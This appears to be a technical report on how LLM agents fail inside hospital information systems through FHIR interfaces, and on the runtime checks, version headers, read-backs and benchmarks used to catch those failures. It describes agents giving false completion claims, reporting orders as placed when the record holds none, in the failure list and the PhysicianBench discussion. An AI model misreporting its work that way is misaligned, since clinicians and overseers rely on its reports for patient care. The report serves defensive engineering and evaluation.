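# How LLM agents fail inside hospital information systems, and the runtime checks that catch them

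## How an LLM agent reads and writes hospital records

A hospital information system is the connected software that holds and moves a hospital's records, orders, results and schedules. An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) run in a loop in which it calls software tools, reads the results and decides the next step. Hospitals have begun to connect agents to these systems, so a program that once answered questions about medicine can now open a chart, draft a note or place an order. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent by the design of the system around the model. Under this definition, a model that answers a medical question in a single pass is not an agent, but the same model becomes one when it can query a database and use the result to choose its next step.

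These connections are spreading beyond the health record. Epic, a large American vendor of health-record software, now lets its agents look up information and carry out tasks in other companies' applications, as Landi reported in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (2026). Attackers can plant hostile instructions in the data an agent reads, but most failures happen without an attacker and can result from a lost reply, an old value or a surname that two patients share.

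### The software an agent connects to

The electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital's central patient record, but departments keep some patient data in their own systems. *A Data-Centric Approach for Health Care and Research* (Schreiweis, Kinast and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement at University Hospital Schleswig-Holstein in northern Germany, which handles more than 500,000 patient encounters a year. The hospital has a core clinical system and separate ones for radiology, cardiac ultrasound, the laboratory and electronic prescribing. Patient data are spread over several of these, sometimes in duplicate.

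According to *Status of Digital Health Technology Adoption in 5 Vietnamese Hospitals* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a laboratory system tracks orders, specimens and results and takes values directly from the analysers, while a radiology system manages imaging orders and stores the images in an attached archive. Pharmacy software handles prescriptions and dispensing, and scheduling software holds the appointments.

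Interface software carries messages between a hospital's systems. *Smart hospital* lists the messages exchanged between one hospital's main system and its cardiology system, which include orders, admissions, transfers, results, documents and bills. Messages can fail on the way, so an order can be in the EHR even though the laboratory never received it. The interface tool in *Design, Development, and Evaluation of an Automated Solution for Electronic Information Exchange* has a dashboard that counts messages received, transformed, sent and failed. *Analysis of laboratory data transmission between two healthcare institutions* traces the path of results from the analyser to the laboratory system to the EHR, and sometimes on to another hospital's EHR. An agent that reads the EHR therefore sees a copy of the laboratory's value, which may be out of date.

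Agents usually reach the record through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard web interface through which programs read and write health records as typed items called resources. A laboratory result is an Observation, a medication order a MedicationRequest, a test order or referral a ServiceRequest, and a clinical note a DocumentReference. A GET request reads resources and a POST request creates one. Health Level Seven (HL7), the organisation that publishes FHIR, offers a sample potassium result, HL7's *Observation serum potassium*, with these main parts:

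| Part of the resource | Value in the sample | What a program can test with it |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Final | Whether the laboratory has released the result |
| Code | 2823-3, serum potassium in the LOINC list of laboratory codes | Whether this is the right test |
| Subject | Amy Shaw, with a link to her patient record | Whether this is the right patient |
| Effective date | 5 July 2005 | How old the measurement is |
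| Value | 5.4 mmol/L | The number and its unit |
| Reference range | 3.5 to 5.5 mmol/L | Whether the value is low, normal or high |

An agent that takes only the number out of this item has thrown away nearly everything that could expose an old or misfiled result.

### The loop, step by step

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated health record and 300 tasks that two physicians wrote for agents to do in it. In one kind of task, the agent must check a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is low, order 10 milliequivalents (mEq) of oral potassium for every 0.1 mmol/L below the threshold.

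A slightly longer version of this job, the potassium task, is useful for seeing how agents fail. The agent must read a low potassium result, order replacement, order a repeat test and write a note. If the result is 3.1 mmol/L and the threshold is 3.5, the shortfall is 0.4. At 10 mEq for each 0.1 mmol/L of shortfall, the dose is 40 mEq. The dose matters because both too little and too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm.

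Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicianBench*, run their agents with a program of about 300 lines, and its loop is typical. Applied to the potassium task, it goes like this:

1. The program sends the model an instruction, together with a description of each tool. The instruction includes the patient's number, the current time, the code for serum potassium and the dosing rule.
2. The model produces a tool call, meaning one request to a piece of software. Here it is a search for Observations with this patient's number and code 2823-3.
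3. The program runs the search and adds the reply to the history of the run.
4. The model receives the whole history again and chooses the next step. Having read 3.1, it calls the tool that creates a MedicationRequest for 40 mEq. The server returns the new order, which joins the history. The repeat test and the note follow in the same way.
5. When the model produces text with no tool call in it, the program takes that text as the final report and ends the loop.

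The agent works only from its instruction and the results of its own searches, and never sees the full record. The program used by Liu and colleagues also cuts any reply longer than 10,000 characters and adds a hint to narrow the search. Worse, some failed searches look like successful ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) points out that a single malformed search parameter can silently return an empty result and derail a correct chain of reasoning. The agent cannot tell that empty reply from the one it would get for a patient who has never had a potassium test.

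The other is the ending rule. The loop stops when the model makes no further tool call, and nothing in the loop checks the final text against the record.

### Why a wrong write differs from a wrong answer

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a wrong answer, which a clinician can read and discard, from a wrong write, which puts false information where other people rely on it. A write is any tool call that changes the record. In the potassium task, a pharmacist prepares the dose, a nurse gives it, and the night doctor reads the note and concludes that somebody has dealt with the problem. None of them asked the agent anything or saw its reasoning. The next day, another agent may use the same note as a source.

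One protection is to limit the agent to drafting. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervised arrangement in which an agent assembles earlier results, drafts an order and queues it for a clinician to sign. The clinician can then catch a mistake before signing, provided they read the draft closely.

### Seven ways the potassium task fails

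- *Invented reference.* The agent's note cites a potassium result that the laboratory never issued, or a guideline that does not exist. A milder form is common in medical models, which according to Ye and colleagues often cite papers that do not fully support the claim.
- *Endless repetition.* The agent misspells a search parameter, gets an empty reply and sends the same search again, and goes on doing so until something outside the model stops it.
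- *Stale data.* The 3.1 was right at six in the morning. Since then a colleague has given potassium and a noon sample reads 4.2, but the agent orders another 40 mEq on the strength of the morning value.
- *Wrong patient.* Two patients on the ward share a surname. The agent reads one patient's potassium and places the order in the other's record.
- *Partial write.* The server saves the replacement order but rejects the repeat test. The patient gets potassium and nobody measures the effect.
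- *Ambiguous write.* The agent sends the replacement order and the reply never arrives. Sending it again may double the dose to 80 mEq, and not sending it may leave the patient untreated.
- *False completion claim.* The agent reports that it has ordered the replacement and the repeat test, when the record holds only the note.

Unlike the other failures, an ambiguous write can't be resolved by better reasoning. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) simulates timeouts in which the server saved the order and timeouts in which it did not. The agent gets the same error message in both cases but needs to take opposite next steps. It can find out whether the order was saved only by reading the record again.

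False completion claims can be hard to spot because the clinical thinking behind them may be sound. Liu and colleagues use the term "output gap" for runs in which the agent writes the correct action in its note but never creates the order. In one of their cases, the agent's written plan for a patient with adrenal insufficiency included an urgent cardiology referral. The agent never placed it, but anyone who read only the plan would have believed the referral had been made.

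These failures also lead to others. If the reply to an order is lost and the agent sends the order again, it creates a duplicate. If an agent copies an outdated value into a note, the next agent can cite the note correctly and still repeat the outdated value.

### Where a check can sit

The earliest point to catch an error is when the agent reads data, before the model uses a bad value. Zhan and colleagues put a software layer called MedGuard between the agent and its tools. It checks that a result belongs to the requested patient, fetches current values again and retrieves every page of multi-page replies. In the potassium task, these checks should find the noon sample.

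A check can also run just before the agent writes to a record, a point Eminovic and colleagues call the action boundary. They use two kinds of check there. A rule check is a fixed, programmed test, such as whether a cited report exists and is current. An LLM checker is a second language model that reviews the proposed action for errors, such as recording a "possible" finding as definite.

In one simulated case, a rule stopped an agent from saving a misleading summary. A CT scan had revealed an unexpected pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung's arteries, and the record didn't show that anyone had told the treating team. A chest X-ray report from the day before stated that a different finding, fluid around the lung, had been passed on by telephone. After nine calls to read the record, the agent tried to save a communication summary for the CT. It correctly marked the embolism as not communicated,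 but it also listed the fluid as communicated in person. A hurried reader could have concluded that someone had already phoned about the CT. The rule blocked the write because the cited report belonged to another examination. The agent then removed the statement, requested that someone communicate the embolism in person, and reported that the task was complete.

After a write, the software can do a read-back, which is a fresh read to confirm what the record now holds. This is the first point at which software can determine what a partial or ambiguous write changed. MedGuard compares equivalent records from before and after a timed-out order. If a new matching order appears, the server saved it. If not, the software can send the order again. A read-back cannot establish whether 40 mEq was the right dose for this patient. The check before the write had to do that, but it runs too early to catch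 a lost reply.

Some failures, such as repeated searches, look harmless at any single step, so the software has to count over the whole run. The crudest check is a step limit, which caps the number of turns or tool calls for one task. Jiang and colleagues allow 8 rounds, Eminovic and colleagues 40 tool calls, and Liu and colleagues 100 turns. A more precise check looks for repetition itself. Liu and colleagues' program aborts a run when the same tool returns the same error five times in a row, when an identical call gets an identical reply five times in a row, or when 15 steps pass without a new call.

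The last place software can run checks is the agent's final report. It can compare each claim that a task is complete with the record, and it can run a source check, which tests that a cited source exists, concerns the right patient, is current and supports the statement. Eminovic and colleagues treat the completion report as an action and send it through the same gate as writes to the record, which closes the gap left by the loop's ending rule.

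### What the system can do when a check fires

Re-reading a doubtful value is the natural first response because it takes little time and doesn't change the record. If a request fails, a bounded retry repeats it up to a fixed number of times. Retrying a read is safe, but retrying a write is safe only after a read-back or when the request is idempotent, meaning that sending it several times has the same effect as sending it once.

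When a check blocks a write, the software can return it to the agent for revision and explain why, as in the embolism case. Eminovic and colleagues allow two revisions per action. If the agent repeats itself endlessly, the software should stop the run, although the agent may already have saved part of its work by then.

Undoing a write means cancelling the order or correcting the note, and it works only until somebody acts on the entry. For example, cancelling a potassium order does not remove a dose the patient has already swallowed. After a partial write, the system can either undo the saved part or complete the missing part. In the potassium task, it is usually better to complete the write by placing the repeat test.

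The remaining option is to hand the task to a person when no further read can settle the case. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, list human escalation among the needs that grow with agentic systems, alongside bounded permissions, auditability and error recovery. A handover is useful only if it lists which orders the server saved and which remain uncertain.

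Blocking a write can be unsafe. Zhan and colleagues note that it can prevent a forbidden change and still leave a required action undone. A safeguard that blocked every order would prevent all wrong orders, but a patient with a potassium of 3.1 would go untreated. Any fair test of a safeguard therefore has to count finished tasks as well as prevented errors.

### What each kind of evidence can show

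Interface standards define what information an agent can get from a server, such as the age of a value, but not whether any agent checks it. Benchmarks measure how often agents complete set tasks in a simulated record, and what they can test depends largely on whether the simulation saves the agent's changes. The MedAgentBench server acknowledges writes without saving them, so partial writes cannot occur, and *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), which uses that server, can assess only proposed orders. Liu and colleagues do save the agent's orders and then inspect the record.

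Fault injection, in which researchers break the tools on purpose, can show that a given fault causes a given failure, but not how often that fault occurs in hospitals. Run logs show the order of events, including when an agent starts repeating the same steps. Reference audits establish whether cited sources exist and support the text. Comparisons of safeguards measure how many errors a check prevents and how much legitimate work it blocks. Studies of human reviewers test whether clinicians catch the errors that the check misses.

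Only observation of deployed systems can show how often these errors affect real patients, and it captures only the errors that somebody notices. This is also the scarcest kind of evidence. Xu and colleagues find that research on healthcare agents still relies mostly on benchmarks and controlled evaluations.

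## What interface standards let an agent know about data age and saved changes

FHIR gives a laboratory result several dates, and only one of them shows how old the measurement is. An agent that reads the wrong date can treat a seven-hour-old potassium result as current.

### Three times for one result

For treatment, the relevant date of a blood test is when the blood was drawn. FHIR stores it in the Observation's "effective" field, which HL7 defines as the clinically relevant time. For a laboratory test, this is usually when staff collected the specimen, according to *Observation Timing*, a definition from ONC, the US government's health-technology office. ONC adds that very often nobody knows where the recorded time came from.

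The "lastUpdated" field holds the time when the server last changed its copy of the result. The result doesn't include the time when the agent fetched it, so the agent's software has to log that. According to the documentation of Medplum, a maker of health-record software, the "issued" field holds the time when this version of the result became available, typically after review, not the date of the test.

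Suppose a nurse draws blood at 06:00 and the potassium is 3.1. The laboratory adds a comment to the result at 11:50, and the agent fetches it at 11:55. At 13:00 the agent proposes the order for 40 mEq. The result is then 70 minutes old measured from the last change, 65 minutes old measured from the fetch, and seven hours old measured from the blood draw. Only the last figure shows how long ago the patient had that potassium level.

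A freshness rule therefore compares the clock with the sample time:

*now − sample time ≤ limit for this type of data*

If the limit for potassium is four hours, for example, the 13:00 order fails the check. The noon sample is one hour old, so it passes, and its value of 4.2 removes the reason for the order. FHIR supplies the times but not the limits. A hospital would need different limits for different data, because potassium can change within hours, while an adult's height measurement can still be usable after years.

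The rule has to handle missing or incomplete sample times. The effective field is optional, and a result without a sample time should fail the check rather than fall back on "lastUpdated". If a result gives a day but no hour, as HL7's own example potassium result does, a program should assume midnight, the earliest possible time, even though this will sometimes reject a fresh result. Times also need their time zones, because 06:00 in a British summer is 05:00 GMT, and a program that ignores the difference adds an hour to the sample's age.

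Checking only a sample's age can miss treatment given after the sample was taken. At 09:30 the 06:00 sample is three and a half hours old and passes the check, even if a nurse gave potassium at 08:00. The check must therefore also confirm that nobody has given the patient potassium since the sample. An agent can test this by searching for MedicationAdministration resources, which are FHIR's records of doses actually given.

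The fetch time needs a limit too, and a much shorter one. According to Oracle's *R4 Overview*, the guide to the company's newer health-record platform, search results are guaranteed to be fresh only at the time of the search. If the laboratory files the noon sample's result at 12:40, an agent that searched at 11:55 will miss it, so the software should repeat the whole search just before the order. FHIR has a lighter request that returns "not modified" if an item hasn't changed, but it would correctly show the 06:00 result as unchanged and miss the noon result, which is a new item. HL7 also warns that a web proxy between the two computers can return stale content, so even a new fetch may bring back old data.

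Researchers have paid little attention to this kind of problem. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 262 papers on validating AI agents and related systems by their main concern. It places 105 under general behaviour and only 14 under behaviour over time, which covers much more than stale data.

### Preliminary, final and corrected results

A recent value can still be wrong because the laboratory hasn't finished with it. HL7's *ObservationStatus* defines a "preliminary" result as one that may be incomplete or unverified, and a "final" result as complete. An "amended" result was changed after it was final, and a "corrected" result was amended to fix an error. A "cancelled" test never produced a value, and an "entered-in-error" result is one the laboratory released and later withdrew.

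The agent's check should accept results marked final, amended or corrected, not just final ones. Suppose the laboratory releases a potassium of 3.1 as final and later corrects it to 3.9. The status is now "corrected", so a search limited to final results misses the corrected value and may return yesterday's result instead. A preliminary potassium of 3.1 may justify telephoning the laboratory or drafting an order for a doctor to review, but not placing an order that nobody reviews.

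An Observation marked entered-in-error is a withdrawn result. Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatientFlowSynth*, a set of chart-search tests built at Oracle, that such an Observation is not a negative result. An agent should treat it as no result and look for another.

Corrections can also arrive too late for any check before the write. If the agent orders potassium at 07:00 based on a result that the laboratory corrects at 09:00, an order that was reasonable when placed is now wrong. To prepare for this, the software can store the ID and version number of the underlying result with each order. On servers that keep a history, it can then search for everything that changed after 07:00 and alert a clinician if that result is included.

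### Missing pages and failed searches

Servers may split a long list of results into pages. The first reply then includes a "next" link, and the program must keep following these links until a reply has none. According to Oracle's *Change Log*, the company's newer platform returns 50 items per page by default and at most 1,000. On Millennium, its established hospital system, the limits vary by type of data, and the reply doesn't always show which limit the server applied.

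An agent that reads only the first 50 results can miss the most recent ones. If staff test a patient's potassium every four hours, ten days in hospital produce 60 results. If the server lists the oldest first, the agent misses the ten newest and will calculate the dose from a value more than a day old. Oracle warns that paging may also return the same item twice and advises programs to keep only the latest version of each.

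An empty reply is harder to interpret than a short one. Under HL7's FHIR standard, a server must return an error code if it could not carry out a search, and a success code with an empty list if the search had no matches. But an agent can also receive an empty list for other reasons. The tool between the agent and the server may turn an error into an empty list, or a valid search may ask for the wrong clinical code. The server may also hide entries. Oracle's newer platform, for example, can filter data by organisation, hospital visit or the user's privileges.

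Each reply from the server includes a "self" link containing the search as the server ran it, which software can automatically check against the original request. If the agent asked for one patient's potassium results and the potassium code is missing from the link, the server ignored that part of the request. Software can also ask for strict handling of search errors, though not every server will comply.

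Mistaking a failed search for "none recorded" is most dangerous with allergies, because a doctor may rely on "no known allergies" when prescribing. In *EHRSummarizer*, Kazemzadeh, Minaifar and colleagues (2026) propose labelling each part of the record as present, queried-empty, unavailable, error or not queried. "Queried-empty" means that the search worked but returned no entries, "unavailable" that the server doesn't offer that kind of data, "error" that the search failed or timed out, and "not queried" that no search was made. They report no test of the labels, but the labels take little effort to add, and the software can assign them without the model's help.

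Even a "queried-empty" result supports a claim of absence only if the search covered the right period, the right codes and every page. Cuturrufo and colleagues show that a failed search can easily pass for a careful answer. Their agents had to decide whether the evidence in a chart supported a claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. Many questions concerned a "completed" hospital visit, which FHIR labels "finished", so a search for completed visits found nothing. In 900 cases where "insufficient evidence" was the right answer, the model GPT-5.6 Luna found the visit in 661. After the researchers explained the FHIR label, it found the visit in all 900, but its accuracy fell from 49% to 29%. In many of the earlier cases, it had been right only because it never saw the records it would have misread.

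### Version checks and duplicate checks

An agent that reads the right data can still overwrite somebody else's work. Suppose the agent opens a patient's allergy entry to add a comment. While it is writing, a pharmacist changes the severity from mild to severe. An ordinary FHIR update replaces the whole entry, so when the agent saves its copy, the severity goes back to mild.

Version numbers prevent this. When a program reads an item, the server returns the item's version number, say 23, in a part of the reply called the ETag. The program sends that number back with its update, in an instruction called If-Match, and the server saves the change only if the item is still at version 23. The pharmacist's edit has made it version 24, so the server rejects the update with error 412. On Millennium, an update without this protection can delete data as well as restore an old value, because the server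 treats any field missing from an update as a deletion, according to Oracle's *Update an allergy intolerance*.

After a server refuses an update, HL7 advises the program to read the latest version, apply its change to that version and try again. If an agent only attached the new version number to its old text, the server would accept it and overwrite the pharmacist's edit. The agent should also reconsider whether its change still makes sense.

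Servers don't all return the same error code when an update is based on an outdated version. An earlier edition of FHIR used 409 for an outdated version and 412 for a missing If-Match. HL7 later changed this, after a complaint filed as *HTTP Error codes for conflict management are backwards*. Oracle's newer platform still returns 409 for an outdated version. *How resources are updated on Spine endpoints using the ReST API*, from the NHS in England, specifies the same code and requires servers to reject any update that lacks If-Match. An agent's software should treat both 409 and 412 as possible version conflicts.

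If-Match protects only the item that the agent is changing. In the potassium task, the agent creates a new order, which has no earlier version to compare. The outdated item is the laboratory result, which the agent isn't changing, so the server would accept the order. A version check therefore cannot replace the freshness rule. Even a search made just before the write leaves a gap of a second or so in which a new result can arrive.

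An agent that creates a new item may duplicate an existing one. To prevent this, FHIR's If-None-Exist header tells the server to search for matching items first. If none match, the server creates the item and returns code 201. If one matches, it ignores the request and returns 200, and if several match, it rejects the request.

When an agent asks the server to create an order only if a search finds no match, the search should look for an identifier that belongs to that one intended order. The software must generate the identifier before the first attempt, include it in the order and reuse it on every retry. If the search instead looks for any potassium order for the patient, last week's order will match, and the server will silently drop today's.

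### Batches and transactions

The potassium task needs two orders. FHIR lets a program send both in one request, as either a batch or a transaction, and the two kinds of request look almost the same.

In a batch, the server handles each order separately, so it may save the potassium order and reject the repeat test. The reply as a whole still has the success code 200, because HL7 uses that code to mean that the server processed the batch, whether or not each order succeeded. The rejection appears only in the entry for the repeat test. A program that checks only the outer code will report to the agent that both orders went through, and the agent will repeat this in its final report.

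In a transaction, the server must save everything or nothing. If it can't accept the repeat test, it also rejects the potassium order and returns a single error. This prevents partial writes, at least within that server. A write can still be ambiguous, because the server's reply can get lost. But since the record holds either both orders or neither, the agent only has to check for one of them to know whether both were saved.

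### What hospital servers support

FHIR leaves most of these protections optional. HL7 still classes the If-None-Exist header as trial use and doesn't expect every server to support either it or transactions. HL7 recommends version support but doesn't require it, and acknowledges that many working systems lack full support and would be hard to rebuild.

Oracle's Millennium supports version checks for at least some data. After an allergy update, the server returns a version number, which the program is expected to send back with the next update. The check may be optional on another Oracle interface, where *Update an allergy* (2024) lists If-Match without marking it as required. Programs cannot bundle two orders on Millennium because, according to Oracle's *Run a FHIR batch (or FHIR transaction) bundle*, a bundle can create only a Provenance entry, which records where other data came from.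 Martins (2026), in *Bundle batch returns 422 fail*, reported on a developer forum that Millennium accepted a diagnosis and an observation one at a time but rejected them as a bundle. Flynn (2025), in *Patient Create*, asked on the same forum how to avoid creating a patient twice, having found no mention of If-None-Exist in the instructions.

The list of permissions for Oracle's newer platform lets programs create medication orders but only read and search test orders. In the potassium task, an agent limited to this interface could order the potassium but not the repeat test.

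The most detailed evidence for Epic is an old feature list from a server at Apotti, a Finnish health-record system that runs on Epic. HL7 Finland's *Finnish Implementation Guide for SMART App Launch* (2023) reproduces the list as an example. The software dates from November 2022, and the server may have been a test installation. The list showed no support for batches or transactions. Programs could create allergy entries, but not with If-None-Exist, and the server declared no version support for those entries. Programs could also save notes and read medication and test orders, but they could not create those orders, so an agent given the potassium task on that server could have written a note about the treatment but not ordered any of it.

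| Protection | Oracle Millennium | Epic at Apotti, 2022 software | Microsoft's general-purpose server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version check on updates | Yes, for allergies | None declared for allergies | Yes |
| Duplicate check on creation | Flynn found none documented for patients | Not for allergies | Yes |
| Two orders in one transaction | No | No | Yes |

The last column comes from Microsoft's *REST API capabilities in the FHIR service in Azure Health Data Services*, which describes a server for developers rather than a hospital's own record system. Google Cloud's *Prevent FHIR resource conflicts using ETags* describes the same version check on a similar product. A team that builds and tests its agent on one of these servers can rely on protections that are missing when the agent moves into a hospital.

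FHIR servers must publish a capability statement, a machine-readable list of what they support. Thomas Jefferson University Hospital (2026) and the University of Pennsylvania Health System (2026) both publish one for their Epic servers. An agent's software can read the statement at startup and block orders if a protection it needs is missing. It should also check for any restrictions on the listed features. According to Oracle's *Get metadata*, Millennium's statement includes features still under development, with a note not to use them in production. Support can also differ within one resource type. Epic's *By Interface Type* lists a way to create body-structure entries for radiotherapy, but only ways to read and search those for teeth.

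### Why a lost reply settles nothing

Suppose the agent sends the potassium order at 13:00 and has no reply 30 seconds later. The request may never have reached the server, the server may have saved the order but the reply was lost, or the server may be slow and about to save it. These cases look the same to the agent, so no rule based only on the missing reply can pick the right next step every time.

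Extra confirmations wouldn't solve the problem, because the last message in any exchange can also go missing. Numbering the requests with FHIR's X-Request-Id field doesn't help either. HL7 provides the field only for matching requests to logs, and the server doesn't use it to recognise a repeated order.

### Four ways to respond

The potassium task shows how the possible responses differ. Suppose the agent orders the potassium first and the repeat test second. The reply to the potassium order could go missing, or the agent's computer could crash after the server has saved that order but before the agent orders the repeat test.

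A blind retry sends the order again, which works if the first request never arrived but leaves the patient with two orders if the server had already saved it. An agent that restarts the task from the beginning after the crash also orders a second 40 mEq of potassium, then the repeat test. Its final report will mention only one potassium order because the new run has no record of the first.

Idempotent requests let an agent retry an order without creating a duplicate. In FHIR, the agent can do this by sending an identifier for the order in the If-None-Exist header. Suppose the software crashes after the server has saved a potassium order but before it has saved an order for a repeat test. When the software resends both orders with their original identifiers, the server skips the potassium order and creates the repeat test.

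This works only if the software stored the identifiers somewhere that survives a crash. It should also store the complete orders, because a language model asked to write the same order again may produce a different one, for example 30 mEq instead of 40 after an arithmetic error. The server would find the identifier, ignore the new text and return success, and the agent would report 30 mEq while the record contained 40 mEq.

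Sending the same update to an existing item twice leaves the same content as sending it once, but it can add a needless version to the history. Davis complained about this in an online exchange among programmers, and Schneider suggested using If-Match to prevent it (Davis and Schneider (2017), in *HTTP, Idempotency, and FHIR*). If-Match creates another problem when the server's reply is lost, which developers at openEHR, a separate standard for health records, describe for their own system. If the first attempt succeeded, it changed the version number, so the second attempt fails with error 412. The agent can't tell from the code whether its own first attempt or someone else's update changed the version, so it has to read the item and compare it with the update it sent.

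Read-back needs no interface feature except search, so it is the most widely usable response. After a lost reply, the agent searches for the potassium order before doing anything else. After a crash, the software searches for every write it may have sent.

The order's new ID was in the missing reply, so the agent has to search by patient, drug, dose and time, or by its own identifier if the server kept it. FHIR allows servers to change what they save, for instance by merging it with existing content or applying local rules, so the software should compare the clinically important fields rather than expect an exact copy. If a colleague ordered the same 40 mEq a minute earlier, an agent without an identifier would mistake that order for its own. This does no harm unless the agent later tries to cancel the order.

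Not finding the order is weaker evidence than finding it, because a slow server may save the order just after the agent looks. Resending would then create a duplicate, so the software should wait and search again first. It should also combine read-back with the If-None-Exist header where the server allows it.

A correcting action is for when a mistake has already had effects. Suppose a blind retry created two potassium orders and the nurse has given both doses. HL7 states that deleting a record implies nothing about the real-world thing it describes. Deleting the duplicate could also do harm, because deleted items no longer appear in searches and the next doctor might not learn about the extra 40 mEq. The right response is to keep the record of both doses, stop further doses, alert the doctor and arrange an urgent potassium test.

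The crash leaves a partial write, and the correction is to add the missing order for the repeat test. If the server rejects the order, a person has to place it by other means. Corrections are also writes, so their replies can be lost and they need the same checks.

The damage from a crash also depends on the order of the writes. If the agent orders the repeat test first, a crash before the second write leaves the patient with a blood test but no potassium. That delays treatment and may waste a sample, but the result will show that the level is still low. If the agent orders the potassium first, a crash can leave the patient with no follow-up test to reveal a problem. Servers without transactions seem to be common, and on those servers ordering the test first is safer and takes no extra work.

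### Keeping track of each write

All of this requires the software to remember what it has done. The conversation history inside the model is a poor place for that, since a crash can erase it and the model can misread it. A short log outside the model, with one state for each write, is enough:

| State | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | The software has stored the order and its identifier but not sent it | Check freshness again, then send |
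| Submitted | The software may have sent the order and has no reply yet | Wait for the reply up to a time limit |
| Confirmed | The server returned the order's ID, or a read-back found it | Go on to the next write |
| Failed | The server definitely refused the order | Fix the cause or ask a person, and do not resend it unchanged |
| Unknown | The time limit passed, or the software restarted while the order was "submitted" | Read back, resend only with the same identifier, and hand over if doubt remains |

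The software must change the state to "submitted" just before it sends the order. If it crashes between the two steps, the log shows that the order may have been sent, and a read-back will show that it wasn't. If the software sends the order first, a crash can leave the order in the pharmacy's queue while the log still shows it as planned, and the restarted agent will send it again.

The easiest mistake is to treat an unknown outcome as a failure. Most programming tools report a timeout as an error, which an agent will naturally retry. A 412 response to a retried update also leaves the outcome unknown until the software has read the item. The final report should keep this distinction and count only confirmed writes as done. The night doctor can then see what still needs checking from a report such as "potassium order confirmed, repeat test unknown after two read-backs".

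### After the server accepts the order

"Confirmed" means only that one server holds the order. The agent gets this reply before the interface software sends the order to the pharmacy or laboratory. The message can then get stuck in a queue, go to the wrong department or fail because the laboratory's system doesn't recognise the test code. In the US Veterans Affairs health system, orders went missing after clinicians had entered them. A read-back won't reveal these failures, because it only checks the server that already has the order. A FHIR transaction can't prevent them either, because its guarantee covers only the server that processes it.

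Interface software can also change a message before it arrives. HL7 permits this and requires the software to stamp any request it alters, but the stamp is meant only to help engineers trace faults. The dose that reaches the pharmacy may therefore differ from the one in the agent's log.

Other parts of the record show whether an order was carried out. A MedicationRequest shows that somebody ordered a drug, not that the patient received it, as Cuturrufo and colleagues stress. A MedicationDispense shows that the pharmacy supplied the drug, and a MedicationAdministration shows that a nurse gave it. The repeat test should produce a Specimen and eventually a new result. Both Oracle's newer platform and the Epic server at Apotti let programs read these items, so an agent can often track an order even where it can't place one. If no specimen has appeared by the time the repeat test is due, the software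 should alert a nurse instead of sending the order again, which could lead to a second blood test for a patient whose first sample was taken but not yet recorded.

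## Benchmarks in simulated health records

FHIR's protections apply only to requests that an agent sends. In tests on simulated health records, agents often fail even though the server works normally and no reply is lost. In the most demanding of these tests, a common failure is that the agent describes an order in its note but never sends it.

### MedAgentBench, from 70% to 94%

In 2025, Jiang and colleagues released a simulated record system with 785,207 entries for 100 patients, taken from de-identified Stanford data. Half of its 300 tasks only require reading records, such as finding a patient's latest magnesium level, and the other half involve writing to them, such as recording a blood pressure or ordering potassium. Most tasks take a few steps, and agents get one attempt at each.

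The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67% of the tasks. It completed 85% of the reading tasks but only 54% of the tasks that involved writing data, and 23% of those that took three or more steps. Some failures were formatting errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced invalid requests in 54% of cases, often because it wrapped the request in code formatting that the instructions prohibited. Other models answered "The last HbA1C value is 5.4%" when the grader accepted only the number.

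Scores had passed 90% by 2026. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) mention that GPT-4.1 reached 91% with a second version of the benchmark's agent program, which added worked examples, a memory and tools that save the model from writing web requests itself. In *Cura 1T*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) report 94.0% for their own healthcare model, 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 91.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.4% for GPT-5.5.

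These figures aren't strictly comparable with those of 2025, because Chen and colleagues also used their own tool-calling program. They also used benchmark scores to decide which versions of their model to keep, so its 94.0% partly reflects tuning to this test. Their account of the errors before tuning is more useful for designing checks. The base model often chose the right clinical action and then wrote an order with a missing field or a wrong code.

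In the original design, the program forwards only searches to the server, because saved changes would require a restart of about 90 seconds before every task. When an agent sends an order, the program checks that the text is valid JSON, the data format FHIR uses, and replies that the request succeeded. A grader later inspects the text of the order, so a score of 94% doesn't mean that 94% of the orders would reach a pharmacy.

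Bellibatlu and colleagues sent one ServiceRequest to two addresses on the benchmark's own server. The server saved the copy sent to the address for ServiceRequests and rejected the copy sent to the general address with error 400. An agent in the benchmark would have received a success message for both. Across 1,000 runs, their agents sent 189 ServiceRequests, and the server held none at the end.

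The design also makes a read-back misleading, because a careful agent that searches for its order after the success message will find nothing and might reasonably send it again.

### PhysicianBench: longer tasks and a record that keeps the orders

Liu and colleagues fixed this problem by giving each agent a fresh server that saves its writes. Their 100 tasks come from real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor sends a question to a specialist, who reads the record and replies with advice. A task can require the agent to read years of results, calculate a risk score, order tests and drugs, and write a plan. Tasks take an average of 27 tool calls. Eleven physicians reviewed them.

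Each task has about seven checkpoints (670 across all tasks), and the agent must pass all of a task's checkpoints to complete it. To check an order, a program searches the server for a new entry with the right drug, dose and frequency. To check a calculated value, a program computes the correct answer from the record and compares it with the one in the agent's note. An LLM grades the reasoning and documentation against a rubric.

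| Model | Completed on one attempt | On at least one of three | On all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 57.4% | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 41.5% | 18.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 37.9% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, the best open model | 18.7% | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| Grok-4.20, the lowest of the 12 models | 5.3% | 9.7% | 1.0% |

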